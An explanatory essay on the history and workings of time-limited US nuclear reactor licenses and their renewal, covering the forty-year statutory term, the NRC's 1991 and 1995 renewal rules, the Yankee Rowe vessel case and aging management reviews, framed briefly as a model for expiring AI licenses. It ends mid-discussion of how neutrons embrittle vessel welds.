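# Time-limited reactor licenses and their renewal in the United States, and whether AI authorizations should expire

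## Why US reactor licenses last forty years

A nuclear power reactor in the United States may run only while its owner holds an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. A first license lasts at most forty years, and the owner can apply to renew it. The NRC has so far granted renewals of up to twenty years at a time, extending many plants' licenses from forty years to sixty and some from sixty to eighty.

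People who propose licenses for advanced AI systems have to decide whether a license should expire on a fixed date or last until someone withdraws it. American reactor licenses combine the two arrangements. Each expires on a fixed date, and until then a regulator inspects the plant and can order changes to it.

### The license and the licensing basis

Most of a plant's obligations lie outside the license document. The NRC calls the full set the current licensing basis, a term it defined in its first license renewal rule, printed in the Federal Register (1991). The basis consists of the NRC requirements that apply to the plant and the owner's written commitments that are still in effect. It includes regulations, orders, license conditions, exemptions, the technical specifications (the plant's operating limits), the design information in the plant's safety analysis report, and promises made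 in official letters. For example, an owner who answers an NRC bulletin by promising to test certain valves at every refueling adds that promise to the licensing basis.

The licensing basis therefore differs from plant to plant, depending on age, site, design and operating history, and changes over each plant's life. Before issuing a first license, the NRC makes a comprehensive finding that the plant's design, construction and proposed operation meet NRC requirements. After that, the owner may make some changes without NRC approval but needs it for others, and the NRC adds new requirements. A plant in its thirtieth year may therefore have obligations that nobody foresaw when it opened.

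### Section 103

The forty-year limit dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (Public Law 703). Under section 103(c), the Commission sets a term for each commercial reactor license. The term may vary with the licensed activity but cannot exceed forty years, and the license "may be renewed upon the expiration of such period".

In 1954, "the Commission" meant the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975. Congress had told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the NRC's *Our History*.

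Paragraph c sets a maximum term of forty years but contains no reason for that number and no test for renewal. The NRC can set a shorter term. Under its regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, it issues a license for the term the applicant requests, or for the plant's estimated useful life if that is shorter. The NRC kept the same maximum in Part 53, its newer set of licensing rules, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Duration of operating licenses*, checked in May 2026.

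### A bargain over competition and investment

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on developing atomic energy. According to a Department of Justice speech (1957) on competition in the field, the policy changed because experience had shown that industry could use the technology, and the government believed free enterprise was the best way to achieve this. But competition in the electricity business was limited, since a private utility ordinarily had a territory to itself. Public systems and cooperatives supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electric service. If the big private utilities entered nuclear power first, they might keep everyone else out.

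Congress put several protections against this into the act. Licenses under section 103 are nonexclusive. The original section 105 required the AEC to notify the Attorney General of a proposed commercial license. The Attorney General then had up to 90 days to advise whether the license would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. If a court found that a licensee had broken those laws in its licensed activity, the AEC could suspend or revoke the license.

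The forty-year term was a compromise in the same argument. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the bill from May 10 to June 18, 1954, and the printed record is *S. 3323 and H. R. 8862, to amend Atomic energy act* (1954). The NRC went back to that record in 1991 to determine what Congress had meant by renewal. In the NRC's reading, the Justice Department and the electric cooperatives wanted a limit of twenty years because they were concerned about monopoly. The utilities wanted a longer term so that they could amortize a plant in full, which means recovering its construction cost over the years it earns revenue. The NRC cited Assistant Attorney General J. Lee Rankin, witnesses for the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and the Cooperative League, and E. H. Dixon of the Edison Electric Institute, the private utilities' association.

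The NRC concluded from this, in the Federal Register, that Congress adopted the limit "for antitrust and financial reasons rather than safety or common defense and security reasons". Its second argument was that Congress set no time limit on licenses under section 104 b of the act, which covered reactors that the AEC licensed as research and development facilities. Every early power plant was licensed this way, because a section 103 license required a formal finding that the type of reactor had "practical value", and the AEC never made one before Congress dropped the requirement in 1970. The AEC still gave these plants forty-year terms as a matter of practice. The NRC reasoned that since the two kinds of plant did not differ in safety, Congress could not have thought the forty-year point had any special safety significance.

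The NRC had a stake in this history because it was arguing that Congress had left it free to conduct a narrower review at renewal than at first licensing, and a time limit set for reasons other than safety supported that argument. The inference from section 104 b is also open to doubt, because Congress may not have expected experimental plants to run long enough to need a limit. The testimony about antitrust and amortization is better evidence. The NRC's account of the bargain includes no estimate of how long a reactor could safely run.

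The forty-year limit is legally binding even though its origins were commercial. One commenter on the 1991 rule suggested that section 103 only stopped the NRC from issuing a license for more than forty years, and that the NRC could later extend a license by amendment. The NRC replied that this reading would let it issue a forty-year license and amend it the next day to run for a hundred. It also rejected the idea that Congress had only meant to rule out perpetual licenses, since the words "specified period" would have been enough to do that without a number. A reactor would therefore need a renewed license to operate past forty years.

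### When the forty years begin

The 1954 act did not specify when a license's term began. The AEC, and at first the NRC, commonly counted the forty years from the construction permit, the earlier approval to start building. Construction therefore reduced the time a plant could operate, and one that took six years to build started with about thirty-four years of permitted operation.

From the early 1980s the NRC counted the forty years from the date it issued the operating license, and it let owners of existing plants apply for amendments to move their expiry dates to match. The industry called this recapturing the construction period. These amendments could add several years to a license without a renewal. They did not conflict with the NRC's later position on amendments, because the licenses still ran no more than forty years from the date of issue.

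In 2005, Congress specified in the statute when the forty years begin. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, it added the words "from the authorization to commence operations" after "forty years". The addition matters most for combined licenses, a newer type that covers both building and running a reactor and that the NRC issues before construction. If the forty years ran from the date the license was issued, construction would again use up part of the term. Southern Nuclear Operating Company applied for two combined licenses in March 2008, for new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the first of those units entered service only in 2023.

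### How the number entered the engineering

Once licenses were capped at forty years, that became a natural period to design for. The NRC noted in the Federal Register that many structures and components in American plants have a forty-year design life, and that their designers allowed for fatigue, corrosion and other environmental effects over at least that period.

Each time a reactor heats up and cools down, its metal parts expand and contract, and enough repetitions can start a fatigue crack. The designer assumes a number of these cycles over the plant's life and calculates whether each part can bear them. To run the plant beyond the years or cycles covered, somebody has to redo the calculation or show in another way that the part is sound, even though the metal doesn't suddenly change at the end of year forty. The remaining margin depends on how often the plant has actually started and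 stopped, so some plants may have plenty left at that point and others may run short earlier. The NRC now uses the term "time-limited aging analysis" for safety calculations like this one, which assume a fixed operating life.

The same horizon also affected decisions about which safety improvements to require. Many improvements cost money once and then reduce risk a little every year, so the case for them depends on how many years the plant has left. Suppose a modification costs $10 million and yields safety benefits worth $400,000 a year. Over twenty years the benefits total $8 million, which is less than the cost, but over forty years they total $16 million. Discounting future benefits would narrow the gap. A regulator who assumes that every plant will close at forty years will therefore turn down some changes that would be worth making at a plant that runs for sixty.

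The NRC checked whether assuming a forty-year operating life had led it to reject safety improvements. By October 1990 it had resolved 249 generic safety issues, meaning safety concerns that might affect a whole class of reactors, and had imposed no new requirement for 139 of them. It screened the 139 to see where another twenty years of operation might change the answer and found three that deserved a second look. It confirmed the original decision in two of them, and the third was already under reconsideration for other reasons. The NRC's calculations had therefore included the assumption, but by its own count the assumption seldom affected the outcome. The review covered only optional improvements. Where a measure was necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC did not weigh cost against remaining years.

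### What the NRC can do before the end date

The NRC monitors a plant throughout its license term. It keeps resident inspectors at each site and sends specialists for particular inspections. These inspectors mostly check samples of the owner's work, so they do not see everything. The owner must also report events above a set level of seriousness, and NRC staff review the reports daily for signs that something worse could happen at that plant or at similar ones.

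Since 2000 the NRC has organized this work through the Reactor Oversight Process. It assigns a color to each inspection finding and to each performance figure that owners report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The colors run from green, the least significant, through white and yellow to red. As a plant's results get worse, the NRC inspects it more and involves more senior managers, and for the worst results it can keep the reactor shut.

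The NRC can also change the rules. It wrote in 1991 that it "can modify the licensing bases at operating plants at any time". To address the danger of hydrogen explosions during an accident, it had issued a new regulation that applied to plants already in operation. For a problem at a single plant, it can issue an order.

The backfit rule limits this power. A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that already has its license. The NRC must ordinarily show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection or only makes the owner comply with existing requirements. A useful but expensive improvement can fail the test, and the plant then keeps operating without it.

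Continuing oversight can include a broad re-examination of old designs without waiting for a license to expire. In 1977 the NRC began its Systematic Evaluation Program, which reviewed ten of the oldest operating plants against roughly 90 safety topics. The NRC generally found that the plants needed corrective action on 27 of those topics, and it expected similar plants to benefit from the same improvements. But this was a special program, and the follow-up was slow. In 1991 the NRC still counted 22 of the 27 topics as open for other plants of that generation, though it judged that none of them called for immediate action.

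In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had corroded an area of the reactor vessel's head the size of a pineapple. The operator found the damage during a shutdown in which the NRC had ordered inspections for cracks in nozzles on the head. The license had about fifteen years left, so a regulator that relied on the expiry date might have acted far too late. But the corrosion had also developed despite the existing inspection program, and an NRC task force later recommended better training in corrosion inspection and closer engagement with plant owners.

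An end date shifts the burden of acting from the NRC to the plant's owner. During the term, the license stays in force unless the NRC intervenes, and the backfit rule requires the NRC to justify many changes before imposing them. At the end of the term, the license lapses unless the owner has applied for renewal, and the owner must supply the evidence that the plant can keep operating. If the application arrives in time, the old license remains in force until the NRC decides. Renewal also gives outsiders a chance to be heard, because the NRC chose in 1991 to offer hearings on renewal applications, although it did not think the act required it to.

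Still, a defect that would justify refusing a renewal will usually justify action as soon as it is found. The NRC said in the Federal Register that if a problem matters to safety now, its solution should not depend on whether the owner wants another twenty years. This raises the question of what an end date adds if the regulator can act on any day.

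## The 1991 renewal rule and the 1995 revision

Since the NRC could already act at any time during a license term, it had to decide what a renewal review was for. In 1991 it limited the review to aging that mattered because a plant would run past forty years, and left the rest to ordinary regulation. In 1995 it rewrote the test for which aging counted, before any plant had completed a review under the 1991 rule.

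### Aging research and three possible standards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began researching aging equipment in the early 1980s, according to its *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991), which contains the final rule and the agency's explanation of it. Staff held a workshop in 1982 to decide how to approach the subject and started a formal research program in 1985. The work had become more urgent by 1986, when the NRC recognized that utilities wanted to run their plants for longer than forty years. *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (Lochbaum, 2018), a history written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, mentions another reason for concern, the rupture of a worn-out pipe that killed four workers at the Surry plant in Virginia. It also notes that Congress asked its auditors to examine how nuclear plants were aging.

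In May 1987 an NRC review group reported that many kinds of aging were readily manageable and didn't rule out longer operation, provided that owners effectively inspected, maintained, repaired and replaced their equipment. A renewal rule would therefore need a way to check whether owners would do that.

The rule also needed a standard to judge plants against. In August 1988 the NRC asked for comments on three:

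- the plant's existing licensing basis;
- the existing licensing basis, supplemented by new reviews in areas significant to safety;
- the standards for new plants in force when the owner applied.

Suppose a plant opened in 1972 and its owner applied for renewal in 1995. Under the first option, the NRC would hold it to the requirements of 1972 and any the agency had imposed since. Under the third, the plant would have to meet the 1995 standards for new reactors. Some of those might concern the layout of rooms and cables, which is far more expensive to change in a finished plant than on a drawing.

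Utilities wanted an early decision. They said they would need 10 to 15 years to plan and build replacements if they couldn't renew, and couldn't tell whether renewal was worth the money until they knew the requirements. The nuclear industry also took a larger part in the discussion than public interest groups did. The NRC counted 201 participants from 89 organizations at a workshop in November 1989, but no public interest group submitted comments. The NRC received 197 letters on the rule it proposed in July 1990, 83 from the nuclear industry and 17 from public interest groups.

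### The two principles

The NRC chose something close to the first option and added a review of aging. It rested the choice on two principles.

Under the first principle, the regulatory process is adequate to keep every operating plant's licensing basis at an acceptable level of safety. The NRC made an exception for "age-related degradation unique to license renewal" and possibly for a few other issues that affect safety only during extended operation. A renewal review should cover these exceptions.

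The NRC argued for this partly on grounds of timing. It said it had a duty to deal at once with any issue that affected a plant both before and after its fortieth year, whether or not the owner applied for renewal. When Mount St. Helens erupted, for example, the NRC immediately looked into the effects on the Trojan plant in Oregon. Saving such issues for renewal could put the public at risk while the application was pending, and the agency thought that examining them again at renewal would waste its resources.

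This argument establishes when the NRC should deal with an issue it knows about, but the NRC also had to show that ordinary regulation would discover the issue. It described its daily review of plant events, its work on generic safety issues and its inspections, and concluded that measuring each plant at renewal against all the rules then in force "would not add significantly to safety". It conceded that its regulation was not perfect and that plants would not always comply with every requirement. The 1990 proposal would have gone further by including in the regulations a general finding that the safety findings behind each plant's first license still held. The final rule left that out, though the NRC still thought its oversight made a new finding unnecessary.

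The second principle is that a plant's licensing basis must continue during the renewal term in the same manner and to the same extent as before. The first principle depends on this, because the NRC can decline to re-examine the basis as already adequate only if the plant goes on meeting it, with equipment that still performs as the basis assumes. The basis can still change. The NRC had proposed to freeze it while an application was under review, but many commenters said owners needed to be able to modify their plants. The final rule allowed modifications during the review as long as owners updated the application every year.

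### What the 1991 rule left out

The NRC decided that it could renew a license without repeating the comprehensive finding behind the first one. It would not need to find again that the licensing basis was adequate or that the plant complied with it. It left out compliance because most violations have nothing to do with renewal. For example, a violation of the rule on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, doesn't happen because the license is about to expire.

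The NRC also left emergency planning, security, quality assurance and management competence out of the renewal review. If an owner relied on part of one of these to control aging, such as a quality assurance procedure, the NRC could review that part. The renewal decision would normally depend on aging and on the environmental review that federal law requires. Outside parties could ask for a hearing on those two subjects, and the NRC amended its hearing rules to allow for exceptional issues at a particular plant.

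Several commenters disputed the claim that ordinary oversight was good enough. They listed safety problems at operating plants, including power oscillations in boiling water reactors, poorly tested motor-operated valves, possible hydrogen explosions and flooding through floor drains. The NRC replied that it had identified all of these problems through its own inspections and oversight, and that this showed the process worked.

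But no one can tell from a list of problems found how many the agency missed. Reviewing plants afresh after years of oversight would give better evidence. The NRC had done this in its Systematic Evaluation Program and had found a good deal to correct. Those plants dated from a time when standards were less developed, so a second review might have found much less. Even so, the program suggests that a broad review can lead to improvements that routine inspection has not.

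Other commenters wanted every unresolved safety issue settled, and the fixes installed, before a plant could renew its license. The NRC answered that its existing process was already dealing with these issues and that none of them had a special connection to extended operation. One issue was whether equipment in older plants could withstand earthquakes. The agency had decided what was necessary but was still negotiating the schedule with utility groups. The commenters' proposal would have made the license's end date a deadline for slow work like this, and the NRC gave up that use of an expiry date when it refused.

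The NRC came closest to agreeing with its critics about a plant's surroundings. One commenter asked it to consider changes in population, traffic and nearby hazards. The NRC said that owners had to keep their emergency plans and hazard analyses up to date, and that its resident inspectors could learn of changes from local media. It admitted that its existing processes in some of these areas were "not as disciplined" as elsewhere and said it was revising its inspection guidance, but it still kept the subject out of renewal reviews. Opponents of later renewals, notably at Indian Point in New York, tried to bring such matters back into those reviews.

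The final rule required less of applicants than the proposed rule in at least one respect. The proposed rule would have required each applicant to compile a list of the licensing-basis documents relevant to the aging assessment. Some commenters called this unnecessary because the NRC already had the documents on file. Others wanted the NRC to demand the documents themselves and check whether the plant complied with them. The NRC dropped the list but required applicants to explain how they had used the licensing basis and to keep the documents they cited available to inspectors.

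### The test of uniqueness

"Unique to license renewal" sounds like a description of aging that begins after year forty. The NRC's test was broader. Age-related degradation counted if it met any of these conditions:

- its effects would differ in character or magnitude after the current license term;
- the owner had not explicitly identified and evaluated its effects for the period of extended operation, with an evaluation that the NRC accepted;
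- it would occur only during the period of extended operation.

Metal fatigue usually met the second condition, because designers had generally calculated it for only forty years. Some electrical equipment also met it. To find out whether a cable will work in an accident late in the plant's life, engineers can age a sample artificially and then expose it to accident conditions. If they aged the sample by the equivalent of forty years, the test does little to show whether the cable would work in year fifty. For this reason, the NRC rejected a commenter's proposal that the rule treat all such testing programs as effective by definition.

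The test concerned the aging, but the remedy for it might have to start much earlier. For example, neutrons from the reactor core make the vessel's steel more brittle, so an owner might need to reduce the vessel's exposure to them years before the first license expired.

An applicant began by listing the systems, structures and components important to license renewal. These included safety-related equipment, other equipment whose failure could disable it, and equipment needed to comply with certain regulations, such as those on fire and station blackout. The NRC also included everything with an operability requirement in the plant's technical specifications, and anything that equipment needed to work. The applicant then decided which items faced unique degradation, justified leaving out the others, and showed that an effective program would control the aging of those that remained.

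The first list could grow very long. In a boiling water reactor, recirculation loops pump water through the core. The technical specifications required only one loop to be operable, but since it could be any of them, the NRC included them all. It also included the pumps' power supplies and the cooling water for their seals, although neither was safety-related. *Proposed Amendment to the Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal Rule* (Taylor, 1994), which the NRC's executive director for operations sent to the commissioners, warned that three of the four categories could expand in this way.

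Deciding which aging was unique to renewal caused more trouble. Suppose a pipe corrodes at the same rate in its forty-fifth year as in its thirty-fifth, and the owner already controls the corrosion by measuring the wall every few years. The corrosion still meets the second condition if the NRC hasn't accepted an evaluation of it for the years after forty. The 1991 rule gave existing programs some weight, but an owner couldn't exclude a part just by saying that a program took care of it, because the NRC feared that owners would then exclude most of the plant.

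Taylor explained why the word "unique" had caused so much uncertainty. Aging is continuous, and plants already had many programs to control it during the first forty years. Nobody had identified a new kind of aging that occurred only during extended operation. A strict reading would therefore have left very little to review, while a loose reading could have required owners to evaluate much of the plant to show that their existing programs were adequate.

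### Yankee Rowe and Monticello

The NRC had expected to test renewal on two plants whose applications the Department of Energy was funding. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was the lead pressurized water reactor, and Monticello in Minnesota was the lead boiling water reactor. Yankee Rowe closed before its owner applied, because the NRC came to doubt whether its reactor vessel was safe.

The vessel is the steel container around the core. Neutrons make the steel more brittle, which raises the temperature below which it can crack easily. The danger is pressurized thermal shock, which happens when an emergency system floods a hot vessel with cold water while the pressure inside is high. Engineers track how brittle the steel is with a reference temperature, and NRC rules required a plant to act if this temperature rose above a limit, which was 270°F for most of the steel.

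In early May 1990, Wessman sent the plant's owner, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, a list of issues to address at a meeting on May 9 (Wessman, 1990, *Yankee Rowe Reactor Vessel Integrity*). The full evaluation that the owner submitted in July put the vessel's reference temperature below the limit in 1990 and 2000, and slightly above it in 2020. At a meeting on August 7, the NRC staff told the owner that its figures were too low (Sears, 1990, *Summary of Meeting with Yankee Rowe Concerning Reactor Vessel Evaluation*).

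The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Yankee Rowe Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity* (1990), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers to its chairman, gives the technical reasons. Water entered Yankee Rowe's core about 50°F cooler than at other plants, and steel becomes brittle faster when neutrons strike it at a lower temperature. One plate also contained more nickel than usual, which has a similar effect. The committee rejected the owner's argument that the unusual grain structure of its steel cancelled out both effects. The owner's estimates differed from the NRC staff's by about 150°F.

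Missing data made the dispute hard to settle. Nobody had measured the copper content of a critical weld, and the vessel's design had prevented inspectors from checking for flaws in the steel next to the core. Reactor vessels normally contain small samples of steel that engineers remove and test from time to time. Lochbaum writes that workers took out all of Yankee Rowe's samples in 1965, after vibration broke two of them loose, and that the owner used results from a Belgian reactor instead.

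The staff and the committee agreed that the plant could run for one more fuel cycle, until early 1992, because a severe thermal shock was unlikely. An NRC engineer, Pryor Randall, dissented. In June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution petitioned for an immediate shutdown. The Commission denied the petition on July 31, but it prohibited operation after April 15, 1992, unless the owner resolved the uncertainties. It also told the owner to cut the probability of vessel failure by a factor of five to ten.

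The owner claimed that its plan would achieve a factor of twenty. NRC staff found that this depended on an assumption that the main coolant pumps, which mix cold water with hot, would almost always keep running during a small leak. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that new analyses had "substantially reduced the staff's confidence" in its own earlier calculations. Staff recommended a shutdown, and the owner closed the reactor on October 1, 1991, the day before the Commission was due to discuss it. In February 1992 the company decided not to reopen the plant.

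The NRC's correspondence from 1990 and 1991 doesn't establish that preparation for renewal revealed the problem. The committee wrote only that the problem had "recently come to the staff's attention". In August 1990 the director of the NRC's reactor office explained the May requests by citing concerns about the vessel's integrity, without mentioning renewal.

Some details do suggest a link to renewal. Yankee Rowe's license ran to 2000, and the owner's estimate was for 2020, the end of the twenty years that a renewal could have added. The director's August letter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991) later enclosed with a reply to a member of the public, also went to the company's senior engineer for license renewal. Preparing for a longer life may well have prompted a closer look at the vessel. But the owner's projection was reassuring, and the doubts came from NRC staff who challenged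 the assumptions behind it.

No renewal review took place, because the owner never applied and the NRC published its renewal rule ten weeks after the reactor shut down. The agency also treated the vessel as a problem under the existing license, writing in its 1991 reply that its decision on further operation would be "totally independent" of any action on renewal. This fits the first principle, since the vessel might already have been unsafe and the reactor's license had almost nine years left.

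The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity, 10 CFR 50.54(f) (Generic Letter 92-01, Revision 1)* (1992) cites concerns from the Yankee Rowe review as its reason for requesting data on reactor vessels. The NRC addressed the letter to every other holder of a reactor operating license or construction permit, whether or not the holder was seeking renewal.

According to Lochbaum, Monticello's owner, Northern States Power Company, told the NRC after Yankee Rowe's closure that it was putting renewal on hold. In November 1992 a law firm gave the NRC a paper with the company's view of the renewal process and recommendations for making it more workable. The NRC no longer had either of the plants on which it had planned to test its renewal rule.

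### The 1995 revision

In June 1993 the commissioners told their staff that owners needed a predictable process. They asked how far renewal could rely on work owners were already doing, particularly under the maintenance rule, a separate NRC regulation that requires owners to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. After a workshop that September, the staff recommended amending the renewal rule. The NRC published a proposal in September 1994 and received 42 responses. Nuclear plant operators sent 27, all of which endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Public interest groups sent three.

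The final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995), removed the phrase "age-related degradation unique to license renewal" and focused the review on the effects of aging. An owner no longer had to identify every mechanism that might cause those effects. For example, a pipe wall can thin through corrosion, erosion or both, and the owner now had to show that it would detect the thinning and respond before the pipe failed.

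The NRC also excluded active parts, which do their job by moving or changing state, from the aging management review. It reasoned that existing regulation would continue to control their aging. A pump that is wearing out will usually deliver less water when tested, whereas a vessel wall can lose toughness for years without affecting how the plant runs. The review still covers the pump's casing, which holds the water in, but not its moving parts.

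For the active parts, the NRC relied heavily on the maintenance rule, which had not yet been tried. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 54* (2000), the maintenance rule took effect on July 10, 1996, more than a year after the revised renewal rule. It was reasonable to expect maintenance to reveal the aging of active parts, but in 1995 the NRC had no record of how well plants would carry it out under the new requirement.

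In 1995 the NRC also excluded parts that an owner replaces on a fixed schedule. When a commenter had asked for this in 1991, the NRC had said it couldn't make a general judgment about all replacement schedules. The NRC also deleted the category of equipment drawn from the technical specifications, which had helped make the first list so long. The 1991 rule had required owners to get NRC approval before weakening an aging program and to report other changes to these programs every year. The NRC removed both of these special requirements.

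The NRC wrote in 1991 that it might narrow the review as it gained experience. By 1995 its experience came largely from drafting guidance, dealing with the owners of the lead plants and reading industry reports. It had learned a good deal about how hard the rule was to apply, but it had not completed any reviews from which to judge which parts of a plant it could safely exclude.

One commenter argued that the changes were so large that they amounted to rescinding the 1991 rule. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that much of the earlier rule remained, including its account of the licensing basis and the regulatory process. It accepted that administrative law required a reasoned analysis for the changes either way, and said it had provided one.

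The staff's 1994 draft would have narrowed the review further. Taylor proposed to examine a passive, long-lived part only if its failure alone would make a system or structure lose its intended function. That would have left out many parts with a backup. But two identical pipes in the same surroundings can wear thin together, so the backup may be no stronger than the pipe it is supposed to replace. The final rule has no such exclusion.

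For parts still subject to review, the 1995 rule was arguably broader than the 1991 rule. Previously, an owner could exclude a pipe or a concrete wall by justifying the conclusion that its aging was not unique to renewal. The 1995 rule required an aging management review for every passive, long-lived part within its scope, even if the part had begun aging on the first day of operation. The owner could rely on existing programs but had to show that they would keep the part working through the added years. The NRC also required applications to address time-limited aging analyses separately. If a calculation based on a forty-year life supported the safety of an active part, the owner had to re-examine the calculation, even though the part was exempt from the aging management review.

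This fits poorly with the 1991 argument about timing, which implies that ordinary regulation should deal with a pipe that is corroding now because it is a present concern. Taylor's reason for keeping such parts in the review was that existing programs and regulation might not adequately control their aging during extended operation. The revised rule replaced the 1991 test of whether a problem was new with a test of whether ordinary oversight could miss a part's deterioration, as it could with a reactor vessel that has been growing more brittle since the reactor first started up.

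## How a renewal review works: the reactor vessel as an example

Applicants still follow the 1995 rule, with some later amendments, as Part 54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text is online in the eCFR as *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants*. An owner selects equipment for review, shows how it will control that equipment's aging, and re-examines its time-limited aging analyses. The NRC then decides whether to renew the license.

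A weld in a reactor vessel is a good example to follow through the review, because every one of these steps applies to it.

### Which equipment the review covers

Section 54.4 brings a system, structure or component into the review if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is safety-related. The plant relies on it, during and after the accidents it was designed for, to contain the reactor's coolant, to shut the reactor down safely, or to prevent or limit a release of radioactivity.
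- It is not safety-related, but its failure could stop safety-related equipment from doing one of those jobs.
- The plant relies on it to comply with NRC rules on fire, station blackout, pressurized thermal shock, the survival of equipment in accident conditions, or events in which the reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't.

Suppose an ordinary water pipe runs above a switchboard that powers emergency pumps. The plant could do without the water, but a leak might short out the switchboard, so the pipe is in scope. The maintenance rule leaves out some equipment that threatens safety only because it might fall on something important in an earthquake. The renewal rule includes that equipment, so the Nuclear Energy Institute warned applicants not to copy their lists from the maintenance rule.

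The reason an item is included, which Part 54 calls its intended function, also determines what the owner has to show about it. The pipe above the switchboard must not leak or fall, but the owner doesn't have to show that it will deliver water for another twenty years.

Section 54.21(a)(1) then selects the passive, long-lived items for an aging management review. The rule lists many examples, including the reactor vessel, steam generators, piping, the containment, electrical cables and the supports that hold equipment in place. It also lists items that don't need the review, such as motors, diesel generators, batteries, relays and circuit boards. Neither list is complete, which left room for later disputes about items on neither.

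The vessel weld clearly qualifies for review because it is part of the boundary that contains the coolant, it has no moving parts, and the owner expects it to last as long as the plant.

### Aging management programs

The owner must show that each item on the final list will keep performing its intended function, as the current licensing basis requires, throughout the period of extended operation. Owners do this mainly through aging management programs. The EPRI's *Aging Management Programs (AMPs)*, a page from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, explains that American guidance breaks an effective program into ten elements. For a program that controls corrosion inside water pipes, they might look like this:

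1. Scope: the pipes that the program covers.
2. Preventive actions: treating the water to slow corrosion.
3. Parameters monitored: the thickness of the pipe wall.
4. Detection of aging effects: ultrasonic measurements at chosen places and intervals.
5. Monitoring and trending: comparing each measurement with earlier ones to predict when the wall will be too thin.
6. Acceptance criteria: the minimum thickness the owner will allow.
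7. Corrective actions: repairing or replacing a pipe that fails the criterion.
8. Confirmation process: checking that the repair worked.
9. Administrative controls: formal review and approval of the procedures.
10. Operating experience: lessons from corrosion at this plant and others.

The elements depend on one another. Measuring a wall every ten years achieves little if the wall can thin from acceptable to leaking in five, and frequent measurements won't help if nobody has set a minimum thickness.

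If a plant's existing programs are not enough, the owner may need to add monitoring, increase inspections or revise design criteria, according to the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*.

Justifying every program from first principles at every plant would take a lot of work, so the NRC staff publish a catalog of programs they have already evaluated. The catalog for initial renewals is the NRC's *Generic Aging Lessons Learned (GALL) Report* (2010), also known as *NUREG-1801, Rev. 2*. It identifies existing programs that are adequate as they are and those that owners should strengthen for the period of extended operation. The newer catalog, the NRC's *Generic Aging Lessons Learned for Subsequent License Renewal (GALL-SLR) Report* (2025), is for operation from 60 to 80 years, but applicants for initial renewal may use it too.

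The NRC evaluated each program in the catalog for certain conditions and a certain record of operating experience, so an applicant that cites a program must make sure that its own plant falls within them. For example, if the soil around a buried pipe is more corrosive than the program allows for, the applicant has to add to the program.

NRC staff audit the plant's programs to see whether they match the catalog. They spend most of their remaining effort on programs that the owner has had to improve to meet the catalog's standard, programs that depart from the catalog, and programs that aren't in it.

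The catalog saves work for both sides and lets reviewers concentrate on whatever is unusual about a plant. It also makes many plants depend on the same judgments. If the staff have underestimated how quickly one kind of corrosion spreads, a reviewer who checks programs against the catalog could repeat the mistake at one plant after another. Revising the catalog and requiring programs to take account of operating experience give some protection, but both depend on somebody noticing the corrosion first.

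For the vessel, the catalog includes the surveillance program set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reactor Vessel Material Surveillance Program Requirements*. The program uses steel samples like the ones workers removed from Yankee Rowe in 1965. The samples sit in capsules, usually closer to the core than the vessel wall is, so they can reach a given exposure years before the wall does and show in advance how it will behave.

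This program measures embrittlement but doesn't slow it. It must also suit the individual vessel. According to the catalog entry reproduced in EPRI's *XI.M31 (NUREG-1801 R2)*, the program depends on the composition of the most vulnerable materials, the capsules still available and the exposure the owner expects. The owner must submit the capsule withdrawal schedule to the NRC for approval.

A longer license can also add to the materials the owner has to consider. According to EPRI's *XI.M31 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, a material in the vessel counts as part of the "beltline", the region around the core, if its expected exposure exceeds 10^17 neutrons per square centimeter by the end of the license period. Steel a little above or below the core might stay under that figure for forty years and exceed it in the next twenty.

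### Calculations that assume a fixed life

Aging management programs deal with the condition of equipment, but a renewal application must also address old calculations that relied on an end date. Under Part 54, a calculation is a time-limited aging analysis if it concerns equipment within the scope of renewal, considers aging, assumes an operating period such as forty years, and supports a conclusion about whether the equipment can perform its function. The owner must also have relied on the calculation in a safety determination, and it must be part of the current licensing basis. An estimate made only for budgeting wouldn't count.

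Section 54.21(c)(1) allows three ways to resolve each analysis. Suppose designers calculated that a nozzle could withstand 200 cycles of heating and cooling, and assumed the plant would go through no more than that many in forty years.

- The owner can show that the analysis remains valid. If the plant has used 60 cycles in thirty years, it will have used about 120 by year sixty at the same rate, so the original calculation still covers it.
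- The owner can project the analysis to the end of the period of extended operation. If the plant has used 120 cycles in thirty years, engineers can redo the calculation for 240 cycles and may find that the nozzle can withstand them.
- The owner can show that it will manage the effects of aging. If the new calculation leaves too little margin, the owner might count the cycles, inspect the nozzle for cracks, and repair or replace it before it reaches the limit.

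An owner can renew a license by managing the effects, without showing on paper that the part will last until the new end date. The owner then needs a reliable way to tell when the part is nearing its limit and a practical response when it gets there.

The owner must also list any exemptions from NRC rules that rest on calculations of this kind, and justify keeping them.

### How neutrons make a weld brittle

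Fast neutrons escape from the reactor core and strike the steel vessel wall. They knock atoms out of place in the crystal structure, and atoms of copper, an impurity in many older welds, form tiny clusters. The damage and the clusters obstruct the small slips between layers of atoms that let steel bend. When steel can't bend at the tip of a crack, the crack is more likely to spread.

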